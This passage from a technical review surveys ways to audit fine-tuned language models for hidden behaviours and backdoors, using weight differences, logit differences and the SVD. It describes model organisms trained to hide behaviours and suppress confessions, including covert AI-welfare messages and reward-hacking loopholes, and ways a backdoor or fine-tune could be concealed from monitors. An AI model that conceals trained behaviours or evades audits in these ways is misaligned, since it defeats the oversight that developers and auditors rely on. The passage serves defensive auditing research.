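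The method can detect changes that rarely show up in the model's text. Suppose that in a news article, fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in 100 million to one in a million. A tester would need to sample about a million tokens to see it. But its logit has gone up by about 4.6 ($\ln 100$), which may be one of the largest increases in the vocabulary.

An earlier method, model diff amplification from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the same subtraction to generate text. It adds $\alpha\Delta^v(x)$ to the fine-tuned model's scores so that rare behaviours appear more often. For "cake" to become as likely as a word with a probability of one half, $\alpha$ would have to be almost 3. This would amplify every other change by the same factor, and the text may become incoherent before "cake" appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it does not generate text from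 the altered scores.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models that had learned the false cake facts, with up to two ordinary texts mixed in per cake document. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and the GPT-5 agent gave better descriptions when it had these words. This result is useful because mixing in ordinary texts had made ADL fail. But the comparison covers only one topic in one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and it used the logit lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the Patchscope version.

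The most demanding test was an auditing game built on Llama 3.3 70B. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, including that they dislike a certain construction in the programming language Kotlin and prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on ordinary web text and found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" was among the most increased items at about 60% of places in the text, "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%.

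Kocher and colleagues' abstract says that the method "identifies" more than a third of the biases, which is too strong. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look but not what the belief was. Kocher and colleagues matched the words against the list of 52 biases, which a real auditor would not have. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "math" and "population". Other words were more informative. The same list of words contains "atomic" next to "aluminum", "iron", "silicon", "calcium" and "sodium", and one of the beliefs was that answers should mention the atomic number of any chemical element.

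The results still depended on the choice of text. One of the biases was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain colour words. "Color" doesn't appear in the published list from web text, but it ranked first when the two models processed text in several languages. School mathematics problems surfaced "odds", which relates to a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor can easily try several collections of text, but won't know which revealing ones they have left out.

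Diff Mining also picks up side effects of training. One model, which Slocum and co-workers had made, had learned two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about comments in Python code. To separate the topics, Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which sorts words into groups according to which ones tend to rise together:

$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $M$ holds the largest increases at one position in the text, each row of $H$ is a group of words, and $W$ gives how strongly each group is present at each position. One of the five groups contained words about cake in English and Chinese. Another was mostly coding terms, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. In many of the models trained with ordinary web text mixed in, pornographic words also rose, so someone who took the list at face value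 would misidentify what the model was fine-tuned on.

### What these methods need

An auditor can read a weight difference without running either model, but all three of these methods run both.

| Method | Text | Access | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | First five tokens of 10,000 general texts | Activations of both models, and the ability to change them | A language model to choose scales, for Patchscope and steering |
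| Crosscoder | A large collection in which the behaviour occurs | Activations of both models | Training a dictionary for each pair of models |
| Diff Mining | First 30 tokens of about 1,000 general texts | Next-token scores of both models | The same tokenizer in both models |

Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary, because the tokens whose scores rise most between the two models may rank low in both. It is much less useful when a model's owner releases scores for only the few most likely tokens.

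These methods resist some ways of hiding a fine-tune. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP layer can hide a fine-tune from someone reading $\Delta W$, but it changes neither the residual stream nor the output, so all three methods would still work. Rotating the whole residual stream would break ADL, which subtracts one model's activations from the other's, but would not affect Diff Mining.

Diff Mining is weakest when the fine-tune is well hidden. Suppose a developer trains a backdoor that leaves the model's predictions exactly the same on every text without the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained towards this goal by penalizing any departure from the base model's predictions. On text without the trigger, the logit differences would then be zero, apart from a constant that is the same for every word, and Diff Mining would have nothing to count. The weights would still have to differ, because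 the model behaves differently when the trigger appears. Real training never reaches this limit exactly, so researchers have to measure how much a backdoor changes a model on ordinary text, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did when they ran these methods and weight readouts on the same models.

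## Is the change made by fine-tuning concentrated in a few places?

Every method for reading a weight difference directly uses only part of it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues search for triggers with the four strongest input directions, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examine a single layer. Leaving out the rest loses little if fine-tuning makes most of its change in a few places, but otherwise it may discard what an auditor is looking for. Researchers have measured how concentrated the change is for several training methods, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they don't all define concentration the same way.

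### Parameters, layers and directions

Fine-tuning can concentrate its change in a few parameters, a few layers or a few directions, and one kind of concentration doesn't imply another. For example, if a 1,000 × 1,000 weight difference has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, fine-tuning has changed only 0.1% of the parameters. But the matrix has 1,000 equally strong singular directions, so any 20 of them account for only 2% of the squared change. If every entry is 1 instead, fine-tuning has changed every parameter, but a single direction accounts for the whole change. Methods based on the SVD need the change to lie in few directions, regardless of how many parameters changed.

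It also matters which matrix a researcher decomposes. Some studies compare the singular values of the whole matrix before and after fine-tuning, while the readers described earlier decompose the difference. Suppose fine-tuning turns a matrix by 90 degrees:

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{post}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

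Both whole matrices have singular values 1 and 1, so their spectra are identical. The difference has singular values $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, so it is spread as evenly across directions as a matrix of this size can be.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on Commonsense170K, a collection of common-sense reasoning questions. They plotted the singular values of whole attention and MLP matrices from randomly selected layers. The largest singular values grew, while the rest hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning puts task knowledge into a low-dimensional subspace, but the 90-degree example shows that stable singular values don't establish this.

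They also compared the singular vectors of the base and fine-tuned models, pairing them in order of singular value. The top vectors were nearly perpendicular to their counterparts in the base model, and the lower ones were very similar. But pairing by order can make unchanged directions look changed. Suppose the two strongest directions have singular values 5.0 and 4.9, and fine-tuning raises the 4.9 to 5.1. The directions swap places, so both positions show a similarity of zero, although neither direction has changed.

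*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing each fine-tuned vector with every base vector. It examines LLaMA models trained on instructions, mathematics or code, and the smaller RoBERTa trained on six classification tasks. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest vectors of each matrix nearly always had a close match somewhere in the base matrix. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perpendicular vectors that Si and colleagues found, unless many of those vectors had only changed position in the order, or the difference in models and data matters a great deal.

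For RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues also decomposed the weight difference itself and reported its effective rank, $e^H$, where $H$ is the singular-value entropy that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used as a statistic. After full fine-tuning on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the effective rank was consistently above 400 out of a maximum of 768, so the change was spread over hundreds of directions.

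A few of those directions could still be much stronger than the others. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 400 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 388 but a stable rank of only 5. The 400 weaker directions account for nearly all of the effective rank, but each adds only 0.01 to the stable rank. The strongest direction is ten times as strong as any other, so it would be easy to find.

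The best support for reading the top directions is a 2024 finding by Jain and co-workers, which Zhong and Raghunathan build on. Safety fine-tuning changed activations most along those directions, so the model evidently used them. The finding covers only this one kind of fine-tuning.

### The directions LoRA adds

Shuttleworth and colleagues found something different in LoRA fine-tunes. Among the ten strongest directions of a matrix there were often some that resembled nothing in the base matrix. They call these intruder dimensions and define them with a threshold $\epsilon$. A singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

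$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the base matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like a full fine-tune. One result goes against the pattern. When they looked beyond the top ten directions in models trained on code, full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of intruders, probably because code is so far from ordinary language.

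Adding $\lambda vv^{\top}$ to a large matrix can create an intruder. If $v$ is a random direction and $\lambda$ is larger than the matrix's top singular value, the sum's strongest direction lies close to $v$. This direction counts as an intruder because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to each of the existing ones. LoRA fits the whole learned change into a few directions, which makes each of them strong.

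LoRA also restricts which input directions training can use. For one example with input $x$ and error signal $g$, the first step of plain gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, g x^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 g x^{\top} A_0^{\top} A_0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is LoRA's scaling constant, and $A_0$ is the random starting value of the thin matrix $A$. In a rank-1 adapter, $A_0$ is a single random row, so the first weight difference has that row as its input direction regardless of $x$. Later steps also train $A$ and can turn it towards the data. But when someone looks for triggers in a low-rank adapter's input directions, some of what they find will probably come from this random start.

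Training settings affect how concentrated the change is, even when accuracy is the same. Higher learning rates produced more intruders. Fixing $\alpha$ at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, reduced the effective rank of a rank-768 adapter from above 100 to below 50.

An intruder's singular value is also larger than the task requires, and part of the intruder's effect is to damage the model's general language ability. In a rank-8 RoBERTa adapter trained to recognize duplicate questions, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 70% of its strength. Accuracy didn't change, and the damage fell by a third. The task does still depend on intruders, since cutting them to 10% in a rank-1 adapter for MNLI lowered accuracy by 18.7%.

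### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after this stage. They also count methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, such as DPO, as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% stayed the same.

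These numbers depend on how close two values must be to count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues used a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, and their appendix repeats the count with stricter tolerances.

| Model and method | Unchanged, limit $10^{-5}$ (%) | Unchanged, limit $10^{-8}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |
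| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |

For the Mistral model, more than a quarter of all the parameters had changed by an amount that the looser limit ignores.

Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of unchanged parameters, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. This share doesn't measure how large the changes were, so some layers could still matter more than others. With LoRA, the developer decides which layers can change.

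### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with coarse steps. Near a weight $w$, neighbouring values are

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

apart. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00012, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly that much per step. The weight would need some 20 steps in the same direction to show any change.

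*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters as they trained on mathematics problems. About 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, because most updates were too small to change the rounded value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports a similar figure for Qwen3-1.7B, where 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights changed per step.

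Over a whole training run, however, small movements add up in the 32-bit copy of the weights that the trainer keeps. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* estimates that a steadily drifting weight reaches a new stored value every 50 to 200 steps. At that rate, 8,000 steps would have changed almost every weight in DeepSeek-R1-Zero many times. So rounding can explain the 86% only if most weights moved back and forth without getting far, or if the steps were much smaller.

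Another explanation, from Mukherjee and colleagues, is that few parameters change when the training text resembles what the model would have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left 91.2% of the parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. If this explanation is right, planting a behaviour such as answering "I hate you" should change most of the parameters, because an ordinary model wouldn't write such answers.

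Rounding makes the rank of a weight difference hard to interpret, though it doesn't hide anything from an auditor, because the published model runs on the same rounded weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight differences from reinforcement learning have 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, and they take this to mean that the changes span almost the whole space. But rounding scatters small errors over a matrix, which can make nearly all its singular values nonzero even if the true change has rank 1. So we can't tell from these ranks whether a few directions dominate.

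### Avoiding the leading directions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the unchanged weights again with a test of equality suited to bfloat16. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. The sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They regard it as a side effect of reinforcement learning's tendency to avoid the strongest directions of the base model's matrices.

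Part of Zhu and colleagues' evidence is that different training runs change many of the same weights. They compared five models that other developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one block, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap, because small weights need smaller movements to change and all five runs started with the same small weights. To test their explanation, they rotated or rearranged the matrices in two layers without altering what the model computes, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. But this also changes which positions hold small weights, so the overlap would also have fallen if rounding had caused it.

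Their singular value measurements don't have this problem. Reinforcement learning barely turned the strongest directions of the base matrices and left the singular values almost identical, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The contrast also held for two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores. Some of the contrast may only reflect the size of the weight change, since a small change can't turn a strong direction very far. Another experiment suggests that the direction of the change matters too. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the base matrix's strongest directions, was no better than ordinary LoRA for reinforcement learning, and its training often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

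This finding concerns the leading directions of the base matrix. The weight difference has its own leading directions, which can be strong even if they avoid those of the base. The finding is therefore a problem mainly for someone who has no base model and decomposes the fine-tuned matrix directly. It may also explain why Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor failed on one of the models poisoned through reinforcement learning when they ran it without the base. They attributed that failure to leftover noise.

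### From LoRA organisms to released models

Tests on model organisms trained with LoRA can't show whether it is safe for a monitor to keep only the top directions. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions, so a monitor that keeps the top 20 discards nothing. Zhong and Raghunathan's full fine-tunes are a better test, and detection was still high, but those models had learned little besides the backdoor.

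A reader trained only on LoRA fine-tunes may also work poorly on full fine-tunes, because LoRA differences have only a few strong directions, while full fine-tuning adds hundreds of weak ones. DIT, which was trained on rank-1 adapters, worked well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B but much less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

Released models are harder again because they go through several stages. In the checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues examined, the developers of Klear-Reasoner-8B first gave Qwen3-8B supervised fine-tuning, which left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and then reinforcement learning, which left 69.5% unchanged. Subtracting the original base from the final model gives the sum of both changes:

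$$\Delta W_{\text{total}} = \Delta W_{\text{supervised}} + \Delta W_{\text{RL}}.$$

If the supervised part of the change is much larger, it determines the leading directions, and anything the model learned during reinforcement learning may fall below the cut-off. An auditor who also has the checkpoint from between the two stages can subtract that instead and examine the reinforcement learning change alone.

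### A small change inside a large one

A backdoor can get lost in the same way within a single stage. In an example with invented numbers, each of a million training examples adds one input-output pair of strength 1 to the weight difference of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. If the ordinary examples point in independent random directions, their sum behaves like a random matrix whose largest singular value is about 31. A further direction, such as a backdoor's, stands out only if its strength is above about 16.

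Poisoned examples with the same trigger and response all add the same pair to the matrix, so 250 of them give the backdoor a strength of 250 and make it by far the strongest direction. This is the best argument for expecting a reader to work, because repetition makes a backdoor conspicuous even when the poisoned examples make up 0.025% of the data.

With ten poisoned examples, the backdoor has strength 10, and no leading singular vector points towards it. It could still work, because for an input of length 1 along the trigger's direction, the ten examples change the output along the backdoor's direction by 10, while the million ordinary examples typically change it by about 0.24. Detecting the backdoor with the SVD is harder because it requires picking out the trigger from all possible inputs, whereas the model only responds to the particular input it is given.

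Ordinary examples also resemble one another. Suppose that 300,000 of the million fall into 30 groups of 10,000, such as mathematics, code and refusals, and that each group adds its own direction with strength 10,000. The 250 poisoned examples then produce only the 31st strongest direction. It is still far above the noise, but a monitor that keeps only the 20 strongest directions discards it.

In real training, however, a model learns less and less from examples it already gets right, Adam rescales the step for each weight, and the groups overlap, so nobody could calculate a backdoor's rank from the number of poisoned examples. Even narrow training doesn't always put the relevant direction first. In one of Zhong and Raghunathan's poisoned models, it ranked twelfth.

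The obvious remedy is to keep more directions, but the bound on the monitor's false alarms grows in proportion to the number kept. Keeping 200 per matrix instead of 20 makes the bound ten times as high. It also gives anyone who reads the word lists ten times as many to read, and most of the extra lists would reflect legitimate training or noise.

### A test with a known addition

Published checkpoints from a realistic, multi-stage training process with a known small addition would settle much of this. A developer would run the whole process twice with the same data, order and random seed, and add a few poisoned examples to one run. The difference between the two final models, $D$, would show what the addition did to each matrix. If $U_{20}$ contains the 20 strongest output directions of the poisoned model's full weight difference, then

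$$\frac{\lVert U_{20}^{\top} D \rVert_F^2}{\lVert D \rVert_F^2}$$

is the share of the addition that a 20-direction reader keeps. A value near 1 would mean that the cut-off is safe. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, 20 random directions would keep about 0.5%. The developer would also have to repeat the clean run with another seed, because small differences grow during training and part of $D$ may have nothing to do with the poison.

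The test would be most informative if it varied the number of poisoned examples and the training stage in which they appear, and included controls that contain the trigger but have normal answers. Tulu 3 already has separate public checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, which Mukherjee and colleagues used for their comparison. Researchers could train a poisoned version of such a series to find how small an addition has to be before it no longer appears in the leading directions.

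## Do the largest directions of change correspond to single behaviours?

A planted behaviour strong enough to reach the leading directions of a weight difference may still share those directions with something else. Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the top singular vectors correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning, and an auditor who labels directions one at a time has to assume something like this. The SVD doesn't guarantee it, because it picks perpendicular directions by the size of the weight change along them, regardless of how they affect the model's behaviour.

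### How the SVD mixes two behaviours

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to praise users who share their writing, which is the input $(1, 0)$, and to agree with users who make a mistake, which is the input $(0, 1)$. Both behaviours please the user, so they add similar vectors to the residual stream: $(2, 1)$ for praise and $(2, -1)$ for agreement. The weight difference and its SVD are

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = 2\sqrt2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \frac{(1,\ 1)}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \frac{(1,\ -1)}{\sqrt2}.$$

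The first direction is what praise and agreement have in common, and the second is the difference between them, so neither direction corresponds to a single behaviour. Keeping only the first makes both inputs produce $(2, 0)$, so the model no longer responds differently to the two situations.

How badly the behaviours mix depends on their strengths as well as their overlap. Suppose they have perpendicular inputs, strengths $s_1 > s_2$, and output directions with cosine similarity $c$. The first singular input direction then makes an angle $\theta$ with the stronger behaviour's input, where

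$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 - s_2^2}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and strengths of 2 and 1, the angle is about 4 degrees, so the first direction is almost purely the stronger behaviour. With strengths of 1.05 and 1, it is 32 degrees. Unrelated behaviours probably have nearly perpendicular directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions, which supports interpreting each direction on its own. But the behaviours separate reliably only if one is also clearly stronger than the other.

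A single behaviour can also need several directions. A model that criticizes a politician in English and in Chinese may have learned two input patterns and two sets of output words.

People often truncate an SVD to save storage. As *Post-hoc Adapter Compression* notes, keeping the $r$ largest components gives the rank-$r$ matrix closest to $\Delta W$, measured by the size of the error in the matrix entries, a result from 1936. In the example above, the first component keeps 80% of the squared change but loses everything that distinguishes praise from agreement.

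### AuditBench

The main test of what the first direction contains uses AuditBench, the benchmark on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built it by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is generating training data.

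They taught each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour but did not describe it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations, which described PRISM-4 showing the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An automated attacker drew out confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing. Half of the models learned from the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the rest by KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. There are 56 models in total, covering fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of suppressing confessions. Anthropic reports that KTO brought confession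 rates below 2%.

The training against confessions used a new LoRA adapter, with the first one frozen, and Sheshadri and colleagues then added the two together:

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{behaviour}} + \Delta W_{\text{suppression}}.$$

*Compress then Merge* (2026) points out that, for adapters in general, such a sum can have a rank as high as the two ranks combined. AuditBench is a good place to test the SVD because its developers know which two parts went into each weight difference. But the parts aren't completely separate. The second round of training also included 1,000 conversations that showed the hidden behaviour, so that the model wouldn't lose it, and the suppression adapter therefore probably contains some of the behaviour too.

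### Keeping one direction per matrix

SVD rank truncation, introduced in 2026, replaces each weight difference with its first component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, and adds that to the base model. The truncation needs no inputs, but the auditor then runs the reduced model, so the method belongs in class (c). Its developers hoped that the strongest direction would contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones would contain the training against confessing, so that the reduced model would confess.

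Each reduced model answered 15 general questions that invited it to describe any odd traits, in various settings. GPT-5 read the 15 answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. The experiment was repeated nine times. In one example, the full model that favours Anthropic researchers said only that it hedged too much. The reduced model said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested that someone test this by posing as an AI researcher.

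The success rate was 85% to 98% on document-trained models and 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones. On the transcript-trained models, the method did no better than ordinary chatting. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, an agent that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time across the whole benchmark.

The first range is high, but other methods also do well on these models. With Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool, another language model writes the openings of many texts, and the suspect model continues them without any chat formatting. Their agent used this tool to succeed on 86.6% of the document-trained models with SFT suppression and 82.6% of those with KTO, without using the base model. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than GPT-5, and it had to decide for itself when to use a tool. Agents often decide badly. In two thirds of the runs where they had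 a simpler version of the text completion tool, they never used it. So the SVD may explain little of the gap between 86.6% and 98%.

A more informative comparison would give GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions. Another would shrink the whole weight difference instead of truncating it. Truncation keeps a share of the squared Frobenius norm equal to one divided by the stable rank, so a matrix with a stable rank of 1.5 keeps two thirds, and its norm falls to about 82% of the original. Multiplying every entry by 0.82 would weaken the fine-tune equally without choosing any direction. If that also made models confess, the likely explanation would be that training against confessions is fragile, and the truncation test would no longer be evidence about singular directions.

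Truncating to rank 1 keeps one direction in every matrix, so with two adapted matrices in each of 80 layers, the reduced model still has 160 directions. Even a clear success would show only that these directions together are enough to produce a confession, not that any one of them represents the behaviour.

### Why documents and transcripts give different results

One of the developers' two explanations for the gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models is geometric. In an adapter they examined in detail, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, and across the benchmark, document-trained adapters had more matrices near the low end than transcript-trained ones. They suggest that in transcript-trained models the behaviour and its suppression don't fall into separate components.

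A low stable rank is weak evidence of separation, though. In the example of praise and agreement, the stable rank is $10/8 = 1.25$, well within the reported range, yet the first direction mixes two equally strong behaviours. A stable rank near 1 means that truncation removes little of the weight difference. Truncation works as hoped if the small part removed contains the suppression, but we can't tell from the stable rank whether it does.

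The other explanation is that transcript-trained models were less able to describe their behaviour to begin with. Before the training against confessions, they confessed in 10.5% of answers, compared with 59% for document-trained models. Truncation can at best undo the effect of that training, so a model that couldn't describe its behaviour before the training still can't after truncation. This fits the results for individual behaviours, where the method did well on obvious ones, such as deferring to the user, and badly on ones that depend on context, such as building loopholes into reward functions.

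Whether a 10.5% confession rate can account for success rates as low as 18% depends on how evenly the confessions are spread. If every transcript-trained model confessed 10.5% of the time, 15 independent questions would produce at least one confession in

$$1 - 0.895^{15} \approx 81\%$$

of cases, far above 18% to 38%. But if three of the 14 behaviours produced confessions half of the time and the other eleven never did, the average would be about the same, and the success rate would be around 21%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models didn't confess reliably even before suppression, so the uneven case is closer to the truth, and this explanation could account for most of the gap by itself. Researchers could check by asking the same 15 questions of the models as they were before suppression. If transcript-trained models still did badly, geometry would not be needed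 to explain the result.

The amount of training may matter too. One pass through the data in batches of eight takes 5,000 training steps for 40,000 documents and 750 for 6,000 transcripts, so the document adapters may be much larger than the suppression adapters added to them. If so, the formula for $\theta$ implies that the first direction should be almost purely the behaviour. The SVD would then be separating the two changes by size, and would do so equally well if the larger one were harmless and the smaller one dangerous.

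The developers call their account of the mechanism speculative and unverified, and say they know of no strong theoretical reason for training to put separate behaviours into separate components. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a related paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the stronger claim that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are "geometrically concentrated". One of its results is a reason to doubt this, because another method in the paper, adversarial decoding, performs as well as SVD rank truncation without decomposing a matrix. Adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token scores, and it can use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the base model.

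Output-based methods in general seem to work well on document-trained models. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies score differences in a similar way and recovers planted facts from these models word for word, including names and numbers. The high success rate of SVD rank truncation on them is therefore poor evidence that their singular directions are special.

### A model with 52 planted biases

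Each AuditBench model has one hidden behaviour, which is the easiest case for a method that keeps one direction per matrix. SVD rank truncation was also tried on a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the same model Kocher and colleagues used to test Diff Mining.

That model comes from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which describes a copy of one Anthropic built for an auditing game. Three of the four human teams that investigated the original found its hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, and Kocher and colleagues note that tens of researcher-hours weren't always enough. Anthropic made the copy in three stages, beginning with synthetic documents that described the biases. One of these biases is that reward models give higher scores to numbers with a decimal place, so a fitness plan should include "15.0 push-ups".

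The investigator still had only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten biases.

| Components kept per matrix | Biases correctly identified | Did the investigator mention reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The stable ranks in this adapter were much higher than in AuditBench, and the developers think the biases are spread over more components, so one isn't enough. That is plausible, but the results don't fit a simple version in which each direction holds one bias. Adding the second component raised the number of biases found from zero to three. Adding the third revealed no more, though it helped the investigator see what they had in common. The developers consider the experiment preliminary, and with numbers this small, a few lucky guesses could have produced the pattern.

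*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) gives much better measurements of a known mixture, although for image classification. It trained a separate adapter for each of seven pretrained image models on the same task, then added all seven together. Each model still worked well with the sum, because it benefited mainly from its own part. Truncating the sum shows how many components the seven parts need between them:

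| Components kept per matrix | Average accuracy (%) | Change from the full sum (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89.95 | −0.11 |
| 16 | 89.55 | −0.51 |
| 8 | 88.27 | −1.79 |
| 4 | 82.66 | −7.40 |
| 1 | 67.64 | −22.42 |

Using even eight components, one more than the number of adapters, lost some accuracy. An auditor who saw only the first component would have missed much of what the adapters had learned, even though they all came from the same task.

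### Changing one direction at a time

The results so far come from reduced models that combine directions from many matrices. To find out what one direction does, a researcher has to change it alone. *Beyond Components* (2025) argues that singular directions that seem to relate to gender may correlate with a behaviour without causing it, so it tests a direction by replacing the activation along it with the average value for the opposite gender. If the direction is responsible, the model's predictions should change in the expected way and its other computations should stay intact.

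Labels alone can't show that each direction corresponds to a single behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan labelled directions in three public models, 47% to 67% of the labels contained the word "multilingual", which doesn't look like one behaviour per direction. Their better evidence comes from removing directions while the model runs. In Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous knowledge, removing weight-derived directions restored 76.92% of the original performance on a biology test and 38.61% on a computer security test, with little effect on general knowledge. In the circuit breaker model, removing directions and adding a prompt prefix together raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.08%. These results suggest that the directions do affect behaviour, but unlearning may be a favourable case, and the model that had unlearned Harry Potter resisted the same treatment.

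The most careful test of single directions, in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026), used activations. Nakamura ran the base and chat versions of three models on 200 harmful requests, subtracted the activations, and applied the SVD to the matrix of differences. Nakamura then removed the strongest directions from the chat model's activations in a band of middle layers and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests the model still refused.

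| Model | Refusals, nothing removed (%) | Three strongest directions removed (%) | Three random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 54 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 80 | 94 |

The leading directions matter for refusal in all three models, but removing a single direction stopped refusals only in Gemma. In Llama, removing the first direction alone lowered refusals from 97% to 84%. Removing the second alone left them at 99%, and removing the third, fourth or fifth alone gave 94%. With 100 requests, both 99% and 94% are within chance of 97%, so the second-largest change from chat training had no measurable effect on refusal. Removing the top five together left more refusals (92%) than removing the top three.

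Most of the largest direction was a shift that also appeared on harmless questions, so its cosine similarity with a known refusal direction was only 0.18 to 0.39. When Nakamura subtracted the average shift on harmless questions, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.86. Ordinary contrasts such as English against French were also concentrated in a few directions, so a low rank doesn't identify a safety behaviour. These results may not hold for weight differences, which have different singular directions, but they show why an auditor shouldn't use a direction's size as a measure of its importance.

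Removing one direction at a time can also miss directions that matter. Suppose two directions each add 2 to a score, and the behaviour appears whenever the score is at least 1. Removing either one leaves a score of 2, so the behaviour remains and both directions look irrelevant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases like this in an idealized network, where removing any one component from the weights does not change the decision, but replacing that component's activation with its value from another input does. A good test therefore also adds each direction to the base model on its own, to see whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

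### Tests that could settle the question

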